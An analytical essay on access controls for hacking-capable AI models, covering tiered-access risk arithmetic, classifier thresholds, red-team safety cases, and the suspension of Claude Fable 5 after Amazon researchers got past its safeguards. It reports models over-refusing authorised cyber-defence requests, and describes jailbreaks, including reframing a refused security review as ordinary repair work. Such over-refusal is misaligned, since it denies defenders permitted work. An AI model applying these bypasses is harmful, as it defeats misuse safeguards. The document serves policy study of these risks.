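The public tier has 10 million users, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 1,000 people. All of them get access because there is no vetting. The safeguards fail against 1% of them, so 10 people get the harmful help they wanted, compared with all 1,000 if there were no safeguards.

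The trusted tier has 10,000 applicants, and 1 in 1,000 is malicious, because attackers seek this tier out. Vetting stops 90% of those 10 people, so one gets in. The developer has lifted the safeguards for approved users, so that person succeeds.

Ten attackers get through in the public tier and only one in the trusted tier, but the one in the trusted tier can use the model's full ability. Someone who beats the public safeguards may find only what Anthropic calls a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Suppose a narrow jailbreak raises an attack's chance of success by 2 percentage points, the full ability raises it by 10, and a successful attack costs £1 million. The expected harm is then £200,000 in the public tier (10 × 0.02 × £1 million) and £100,000 in the trusted tier (1 × 0.10 × £1 million). If a narrow jailbreak raised the chance of success by less than a tenth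 as much as the full ability, the one approved attacker would do more expected harm than the ten public ones together.

The harm averages 2p per public user and about £10 per approved user, so the developer has good reason to watch approved users closely, even though public users cause more harm in total.

It could also vet everybody. At £50 a check, vetting 10 million people would cost £500 million, while vetting only the 10,000 applicants would cost £500,000. If vetting everybody replaced the public safeguards and stopped 90% of attackers, 100 would still get through, ten times as many as with the safeguards. Safeguards work better than vetting for a large group of people who mostly don't need the dangerous ability, but they work poorly for penetration testers, because much of what they block is the testers' job.

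### When to block a request

A developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

Let q be the probability that a request is harmful. Answering it has an expected loss of q times the loss from missing a harmful request. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − q) times the loss from wrongly blocking a harmless one. The developer should block when answering has the larger expected loss. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same rule as a cut-off, blocking when q exceeds the loss from a wrong block divided by the sum of the losses from a wrong block and a miss. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the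 cut-off is about 1 in 100,000.

The probability q depends on how common harmful requests are and on what this one looks like. Let p be the share of all requests that are harmful. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the request itself. If 30% of harmful requests name a live website and 3% of harmless ones do, naming one has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the starting odds, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds that the request is harmful. The rule then becomes:

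Block when the likelihood ratio exceeds ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of missing)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and letting a harmful request through is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the limit is 9,999 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.1. A ratio below 1 means the request looks more like a harmless one, so with a limit of 0.1 the developer should block some requests that are several times more typical of honest users than of attackers. Anthropic's safety margin has the same effect. A request for a cake recipe still gets through because harmful requests almost never look like that, which puts its ratio far below 0.1.

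A fallback reduces the harm of wrongly blocking a request, which lowers the threshold for blocking and justifies blocking more. If freely available models give the same help, failing to block a harmful request does less damage, so the developer can block less.

Most blocked requests will be harmless, because harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical case from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence disrupts 1,000 honest users to stop 9 attacks.

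*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent reoffending, derives how strong the evidence must be for a warning to be right at least half the time. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, its formula requires a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, which is 100,000 times the limit in the example. The standards differ because a wrong prediction of violence can take away someone's freedom, while a wrong block usually delays a programmer.

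### What vetting changes

To apply the rule to the trusted tier, we can treat the malicious share of its members as p, assuming that honest and malicious members send similar numbers of requests. After vetting, the tier has one attacker and 9,990 honest members, so p is about 1 in 10,000, the same as in the public tier. Vetting stops 90% of attackers, but this only offsets the tier having attracted ten times the share of attackers. The limit is still 0.1, and vetting hasn't produced a lower risk per member that would justify relaxing the safeguards.

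The justification has to come from the value of defenders' work. A classifier that wrongly blocks a student's question about hacking wastes a little of the student's time, but if it blocks a hospital's security team from testing a repair, patients' records may stay exposed. If a wrong block does 100 times as much harm in the trusted tier, the limit rises from 0.1 to 10.

Better vetting has a similar effect. If it stops 99% of malicious applicants, the expected number of attackers falls to 0.1, p falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the limit rises to about 1. The developer then blocks only requests that are more typical of attackers than of defenders, even if it gives defenders' work no extra weight.

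Knowing a user's job also changes how strongly a request suggests an attack. Suppose 40% of attackers' requests are for exploits, compared with 0.1% of other public requests. The likelihood ratio for an exploit request is then 400, and about 1 in 26 such requests is harmful. Among penetration testers, perhaps 20% of honest requests are for exploits, so the ratio falls to 2. With 90% vetting, only about 1 in 5,000 exploit requests in this group is harmful.

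That is a large improvement, but a ratio of 2 is still above the limit of 0.1. To allow the request, the developer would have to value the testers' work more than 20 times as highly as ordinary users' work. With 99% vetting, the developer would have to value it slightly more than twice as highly. It is also hard to defend using a cost ratio of 1 to 100,000 for every exploit, since many could do only modest damage.

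Models can be bad at judging this evidence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised didn't remove the difference. Such words reveal little about intent in a group where everyone uses them.

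*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that the decision to refuse a request should depend partly on who the user is, and argues that this would reduce both refusals of legitimate requests and answers to harmful ones. The arithmetic supports this as long as the checks on users exclude enough attackers. But the title is too optimistic, because a tier for trusted users also gives attackers a reason to apply.

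### Why attackers seek out trusted tiers

A trusted tier for hacking has a problem similar to adverse selection in insurance, where the people keenest to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim on it. Most novelists, students and accountants have no reason to apply, so the applicants are mainly people who want help with hacking, whether for honest work or for crime.

Identity checks deter some criminals, but those who apply anyway are likely to be more skilled and determined. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) include this effect in a model of cyber risk in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They assume that vetting lets in about 1% of low-skilled attackers but nearly all state hackers, who can pose as legitimate users. After allowing for other protections, they estimate that low-skilled attackers would cause 0.1% of the harm they would cause with public access, and state hackers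 9%.

Attackers can also move between tiers. In the invented example, the public safeguards defeat 990 malicious users. If a tenth of them then apply for trusted access, the number of malicious applicants rises from 10 to 109. Vetting that stops 90% would then let in about 11 attackers instead of one. It would have to stop 99% to let in only about one.

A developer that strengthens its public safeguards should therefore check whether its trusted tier has started to attract different applicants. The formula can't predict this by itself, because it treats the malicious share as fixed.

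### One jailbreak or one leaked account

Multiplying the chance of passing vetting by the chance of beating safeguards assumes that the two are independent, but the same skills may help with both. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to enter a tier that keeps its safeguards on. If vetting stops 90% and safeguards stop 99%, multiplying gives one expected success. But if the ten people who can beat the safeguards can also fake the credentials needed to pass vetting, all ten succeed. Vetting then prevents no successful attacks, because it stops only people whom the safeguards would have stopped anyway.

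Attackers also share what they find. The table shows two such failures in the invented example, on the assumption that every malicious public user learns of a universal jailbreak and gets the full ability from it.

| What happens | Public attackers who succeed | Public expected harm | Trusted attackers who succeed | Trusted expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protections work as planned | 10 | £200,000 | 1 | £100,000 |
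| A universal jailbreak works all year | 1,000 | £100 million | 1 | £100,000 |
| The developer repairs it after a week | 29 | £2.1 million | 1 | £100,000 |
| A thief uses one approved account | 10 | £200,000 | 2 | £200,000 |
| A thief sells that account to 50 criminals | 10 | £200,000 | 51 | £5.1 million |

A jailbreak that works for a year multiplies successes by 100, and it multiplies expected harm by 500 because each attacker also gets more help. Even a 1% chance of such a jailbreak would add about £1 million to the year's expected harm, five times the public tier's original total. Fixing the jailbreak within a week prevents most of the damage, because only about 19 of the year's 1,000 attackers are active that week.

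A leaked account does more damage when many people use it. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reported that criminals increasingly buy and resell stolen logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The security company CrowdStrike described one group that used a company's AI account to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Limiting how fast an account can send requests would contain some of this misuse, but it wouldn't stop a few buyers who are careful to stay under the limit.

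Outsiders may not even need a stolen login, and Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group had reached Mythos Preview in April partly because one member was an Anthropic contractor. Anterola and colleagues allow for such cases by adding leakage at the end of their formula. They estimate exposure, meaning the risk under restricted access as a fraction of the risk under public access, as follows:

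Exposure = access × capability retained × volume of use × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Leakage is added separately because someone who steals an approved account bypasses vetting. If leakage is 2%, exposure can't fall below 2%, even if vetting stops every malicious applicant. Past a certain point, a developer reduces exposure more by protecting approved accounts than by vetting applicants more strictly.

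### How a safety case measures safeguards

Engineers in fields such as defence write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds for AI misuse. Developers can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that it is capable enough but protections control the danger.

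In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) develop a safeguards-based safety case for an imaginary developer. They measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. This is more informative than a single pass rate because safeguards often delay attackers without stopping them, and some attackers give up.

The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents a whole route to disaster. It then pays a red team to attack the safeguards and get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unprotected model's answer. Each red-team member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours of effort.

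Clymer and colleagues test bans separately because repeatedly banning the testers would interrupt the main test. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get around identity checks and open a new account, and that time determines the penalty. Safeguards and user controls are therefore both measured in hours of an attacker's time.

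Specialists estimate the remaining quantities, including the number of attempts each year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and the chance of success after a given time, p(t). The risk is:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by f(t), the share of attackers who give up at time t. The developer subtracts the risk with no model from the risk with the protected model.

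In another invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year. Half of the attackers give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. An attempt would take 30 days without safeguards, and safeguards add 60 days.

| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 2% | 6% | 4 |
| Model without safeguards | 10% | 20% | 15 |
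| Model with safeguards | 4% | 10% | 7 |

With safeguards, it takes 90 days of effort to achieve what would otherwise take 30, and the model adds 3 successes instead of 11. The same safeguards would be much less effective against people willing to spend a year on an attack.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that responds within one month is fast enough. This result depends on their assumption that attackers need weeks or months of help, as someone making a biological weapon might. It is much less reassuring for hacking, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

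Their safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't address the well-funded groups that worry Anthropic. They also assume a fixed number of independent attempts each year, although an easier attack would probably attract more people. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but it is still useful because it makes developers write down their assumptions.

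### The numbers nobody has

Developers know how many users they have. The other factors in the formula are much harder to find out.

Ban counts don't show what share of users are malicious. According to its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June for all kinds of violation, and overturned about 42,000 bans after appeals. That total includes people who had no wish to attack anyone. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined a subset of the company's bans, 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking over a year. The total for all violations is more than 13,000 times as large, although it covers half as long. The 832 accounts also exclude every attacker Anthropic failed to catch.

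Nobody has published the share of malicious applicants who pass vetting for Daybreak or Mythos. The chance of getting past safeguards is only slightly better known. Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5 measured the share of tasks that one attacking program completed, but the formula uses the share of real attackers who succeed.

Uplift is hard even to define as one number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated that AI increased the risk in seven. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a better chance of success and greater damage, and no single factor dominated. A formula that counts only the better chance of success will understate the harm.

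Anterola and colleagues put figures on the whole calculation anyway. They start from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they estimate the following added harm.

| Type of access | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Public, without extra filtering | $67.9 billion |
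| Public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted users only | $0.32 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues consider this a measurable target for auditors to check, and write that labeling a release "trusted access" is not enough.

They acknowledge that their figures for the effect of each type of access are guesses. They assume that safety filters remove less than half of the harm, whereas the example of the invented public tier was based on safeguards stopping 99% of attackers. Using their figure instead would raise the number of successful public attackers from 10 to about 580. Whether a public release looks acceptable depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

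The estimate for trusted access also depends on who causes the harm. About 73% of the harm in the public case comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing and simple ransomware, whose perpetrators are relatively easy to exclude. Anterola and colleagues chose that split themselves. If skilled attackers cause more of the harm, trusted access is riskier than the table indicates. They also leave out the model's benefits to defenders, which makes every type of access look worse.

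Multiplying uncertain figures also multiplies their errors, so if three factors are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts for a range for each factor, then drawing values from those ranges many times to see how widely the results vary. This shows the uncertainty, but it can't correct a range that every expert got wrong.

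Developers could measure some of these factors. Shops test their age checks by sending in teenagers to try to buy alcohol. Similarly, an AI company could hire outsiders to apply for trusted access with false credentials, then publish how many it approved. Readers would still learn little about how well its vetting works against a foreign intelligence service, but they would have a measured approval rate for false applications instead of a guess.

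## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep it from every foreign national. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of its safeguards, and officials decided that this made the model a threat to national security. Anthropic accepted that the method worked but denied that it made Fable 5 unsafe to sell.

### Nineteen days offline

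Anthropic told officials about the 9 June release several times beforehand and they didn't object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic, cited by the Miami Herald, even said that the government had tested the model and approved its release.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Its researchers tested Fable 5 soon after the model's launch and told Anthropic what they had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding then reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that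 he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

At least five other companies also called officials. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, to help review the problem. The agency replied that it thought someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

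Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat. Soon after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States.

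The second part comes from the "deemed export" rule. As the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

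Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the Sunday, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

### What the researchers found

Katie Moussouris gives the fullest outside account of the Amazon report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She runs the company Luta Security, and Anthropic had sent her the report for an opinion. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

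A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could read the repairs as a list of weaknesses. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. In her view, the model answered the requests because they were defensive, and blocking them would make it worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It called the whole finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. But Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploits completely, so the safeguards seem to have failed in that case, even if the result was harmless.

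### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave people nothing they couldn't get from other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

Many security experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The letter said that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could reproduce what had alarmed the government. Stamos later reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters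 he had found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. The others could still judge whether other models can find and repair flaws like these, since anyone with a subscription can check that.

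The letter also said that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. If the letter were right, there would be little reason to restrict Mythos. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack without human help. He added that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon hadn't claimed otherwise.

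Anthropic's comparison shows only that weaker models could match the results in the report, which came from known and planted flaws. It doesn't show what the same technique would have found in code with unknown flaws, where a Mythos-class model should do better than Haiku. I expect the classifiers would have caught much of that work, but repeating Amazon's examples can't establish this.

### The government's reasons

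The Commerce Department didn't publish or explain the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. Readers have to infer the department's reasons from the leaked letter, an adviser's public posts and officials who mostly spoke anonymously.

According to Cyber Security News, the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use". These are grounds for keeping a technology from foreign armies and spies. They don't explain why Amazon's finding mattered, and Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics.

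David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, made the fullest public case in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He argued that only the guardrails separated a consumer product from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. By that reasoning, a way around the guardrails was a serious problem. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal.

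Other officials complained mainly about the company's attitude. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that a White House official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging".

Some of the reported reasons for the suspension had little to do with the bypass. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which no change to Fable 5 could achieve. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their discussions of the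 bypass.

Anthropic and the administration had also disagreed over Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

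Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the order and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Mark Warner, also a Democrat, accepted that export limits on AI models might sometimes be warranted. But in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he said such decisions needed clear rules and consistent standards, and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had motivated this one. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the government, including a bitter one with the Pentagon.

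Officials had some reason to act on 12 June. They had a warning from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, an opinion from the NSA, and Anthropic's own statements about the capabilities its guardrails blocked. A small bypass can also lead to a large one. A pause of a few days to investigate would have been easy to defend, but nineteen days is harder to justify without a published finding, especially as the models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale throughout.

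An official told Axios that the government left other models alone because they didn't reach the bar that Mythos had set. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That jailbreak was much broader than anything in public reports of Amazon's finding, yet GPT-5.5 stayed available. The government seems to have judged Fable 5 by what it could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by what had got past them.

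### Vetted defenders lose their model too

Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards. Approved users of Mythos 5 already had the model without its hacking safeguards, so a way around those safeguards in Fable 5 gave them nothing new. The order still covered both models, and companies that had been using Mythos 5 to repair important software lost access the same evening as everyone else.

Nationality is also a poor way to decide who should have a hacking model. The order as written would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 and barred a Canadian engineer who protects a hospital. Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members based on what they defended and how well they protected themselves. Stamos warned that taking good models from defenders was dangerous while China was stockpiling software flaws. Moussouris asked the government to restore access for Glasswing.

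Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that when the government relented, it first restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and notes that this mirrored Anthropic's original approach. Known users could have Mythos 5, the more dangerous version with fewer safeguards, while the public had to wait for the version with more. Glasswing's foreign members, who had passed the same checks as the American ones, were still waiting for access on 30 June.

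### Scoring a jailbreak

In June the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one that uses four measures, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The last column below applies these measures to Amazon's finding.

| Measure | What it asks | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available? | Nowhere, if Anthropic's tests are right |
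| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | Several flaws, but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Little skill at prompting, but several manual steps afterwards |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Very easily, since it was simple and soon became public |

In July Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

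Capability gain, the first measure, matters most because a score of zero there ends the scoring at CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score CJS-0, however easy it was to discover. But if the NSA was right that someone could remove the guardrails, the technique might have given access to abilities that no other public model had, in which case the other three scores would count. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but they could at least have used it to see that they needed to test whether the technique gave access to such abilities.

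Moussouris's defence of the model could also count against it under the draft. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. The draft treats a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to patch as a reason to raise the level. She was partly right about the drawback of a fix. Anthropic's stricter classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming.

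Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in software that many programs use to keep records. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcomed the scale in August and called on other developers to join. But they objected that AI companies grade the jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to play them down. They want an independent body to receive reports, score them and tell every affected company. Amazon's finding illustrates the problem, since its score of zero rests largely on tests by the company whose product was off the market.

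CNAS had proposed four measures of its own a few days before Anthropic did. Three are similar to Anthropic's, but the fourth replaces ease of weaponization with whether a jailbreak still works over a long conversation or a long unsupervised task. That measure would be relevant to the AI Security Institute's attack on Fable 5, which worked on single questions within hours but took days to extend to multi-step tasks. CNAS also proposed that government agencies reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond.

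Anthropic now lets anyone report a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay for the reports. It calls the severity scale an early draft and has asked outsiders to criticise it.

### What one bypass can refute

After one crash, an airline can no longer claim that its planes never crash. It may still be right that it crashes less often than its competitors, but it has to give the figures.

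People read Anthropic's launch claim in both ways. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) described Fable 5 as the "supposed safe version" of Mythos, with guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and observed that the restriction had lasted only days. If Anthropic was promising that nobody could misuse the model this way, a single bypass was enough to break the promise. Press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan suggest that officials also insisted on an absolute standard, with guardrails that nobody could get around. Experts generally think that no developer can build such guardrails today.

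Anthropic had said at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. On 12 June it said that its defences made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". It had called the model "safe for general use" at launch, but by 30 June it was describing safeguards "to make it safer for general use". The change in wording may have been unintentional, but "safer" is more accurate.

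The government also accepted safeguards that were less than perfect. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards for testing. None of these commitments requires a model that nobody can jailbreak, though Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

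One bypass doesn't disprove a claim about how a model's risk compares with that of other models, but the claim has to specify what is being compared. Anthropic's 12 June statement didn't specify which existing models it meant or how their risk had been measured. The later test on eight models was a proper comparison, but only of what one bypass produced. The product's overall risk also depends on how often attackers get past its safeguards and what they obtain when they do.

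Suppose attackers beat an older model's safeguards in 50 of every 100 attempts, and each success does £1,000 of damage. A newer model's safeguards fail in only 5 of every 100 attempts, but it is so much better at hacking that each success does £20,000 of damage. Per 100 attempts, the older model causes £50,000 of damage and the newer one £100,000, so the newer model is twice as dangerous even though its safeguards fail a tenth as often. Showing that one weak jailbreak of the newer model did only £1,000 of damage wouldn't change that.

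FAR.AI, the research group Gleave runs, published a more clearly defined comparison in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than about $14,000, but they jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Because the models, the kind of attack and the unit of measurement are specified, a critic can repeat the test or dispute the method. However, the comparison covers only the strength of the safeguards, not how much more an attacker gains from one model than from another.

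Even a well-specified comparison can set too low a standard. If each new model only has to be about as risky as those already on sale, and each is slightly riskier than the last, the accepted risk rises with every release without anyone deciding it should. A model can also become "comparable to existing models" without improving, because competitors have released something worse.

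## Are the restrictions really about safety, and are they fair?

Restricting a hacking model can reduce misuse even if the company's real reason is money. Similarly, a supermarket that limits each customer to two packets of paracetamol because it is short of stock still makes overdoses slightly harder. A company with good motives can also impose a restriction that achieves nothing.

Critics have accused AI companies of advertising danger to sell their products, or of citing it to hide a shortage of computing power. These accusations are mostly about motive, but if the danger is exaggerated, there is also less risk for the restriction to reduce. Other critics question whether restrictions reduce risk at all, because rival models catch up too quickly. Some complain that access goes to large, well-connected organisations and that governments now influence who gets it. These complaints are mainly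 about fairness, but they also concern risk if important defenders are left without access.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The sceptic complained that Anthropic had announced a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate, and that nobody knew under what conditions the model had found flaws or how much people had helped it. Marcus was less dismissive. He doubted that Mythos Preview matched human intelligence in general, but pointed out that AI can cause harm without matching it.

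A few outsiders could evaluate the model, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up over previous frontier models", when models' hacking skills were already improving quickly.

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding flaws and writing exploits as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model may be much better at one than the other.

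Epoch AI combined about 15 exploit tests into a single score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five months.

Epoch AI found understandable reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's members received a stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older tests, so those tests couldn't distinguish between them.

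The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 well-known organisations published, and found the total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also started searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, so the total could have risen even if their tools were no better at finding flaws.

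Curl is a useful test of Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. However, curl is among the most closely inspected programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. By contrast, the security firm Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

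Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'". It thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws might be mainly that the model raises fewer false alarms and better distinguishes serious flaws from minor ones.

Some of the evidence that impressed people in April was poor, though. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) object to treating a software flaw's age as a sign of the model's skill. The flaw in OpenBSD had gone unrepaired for 27 years, but that doesn't show that it was serious or hard to find, or even that nobody had found it. Government contractors and private exploit sellers have searched code like this for decades, and they don't publish what they find.

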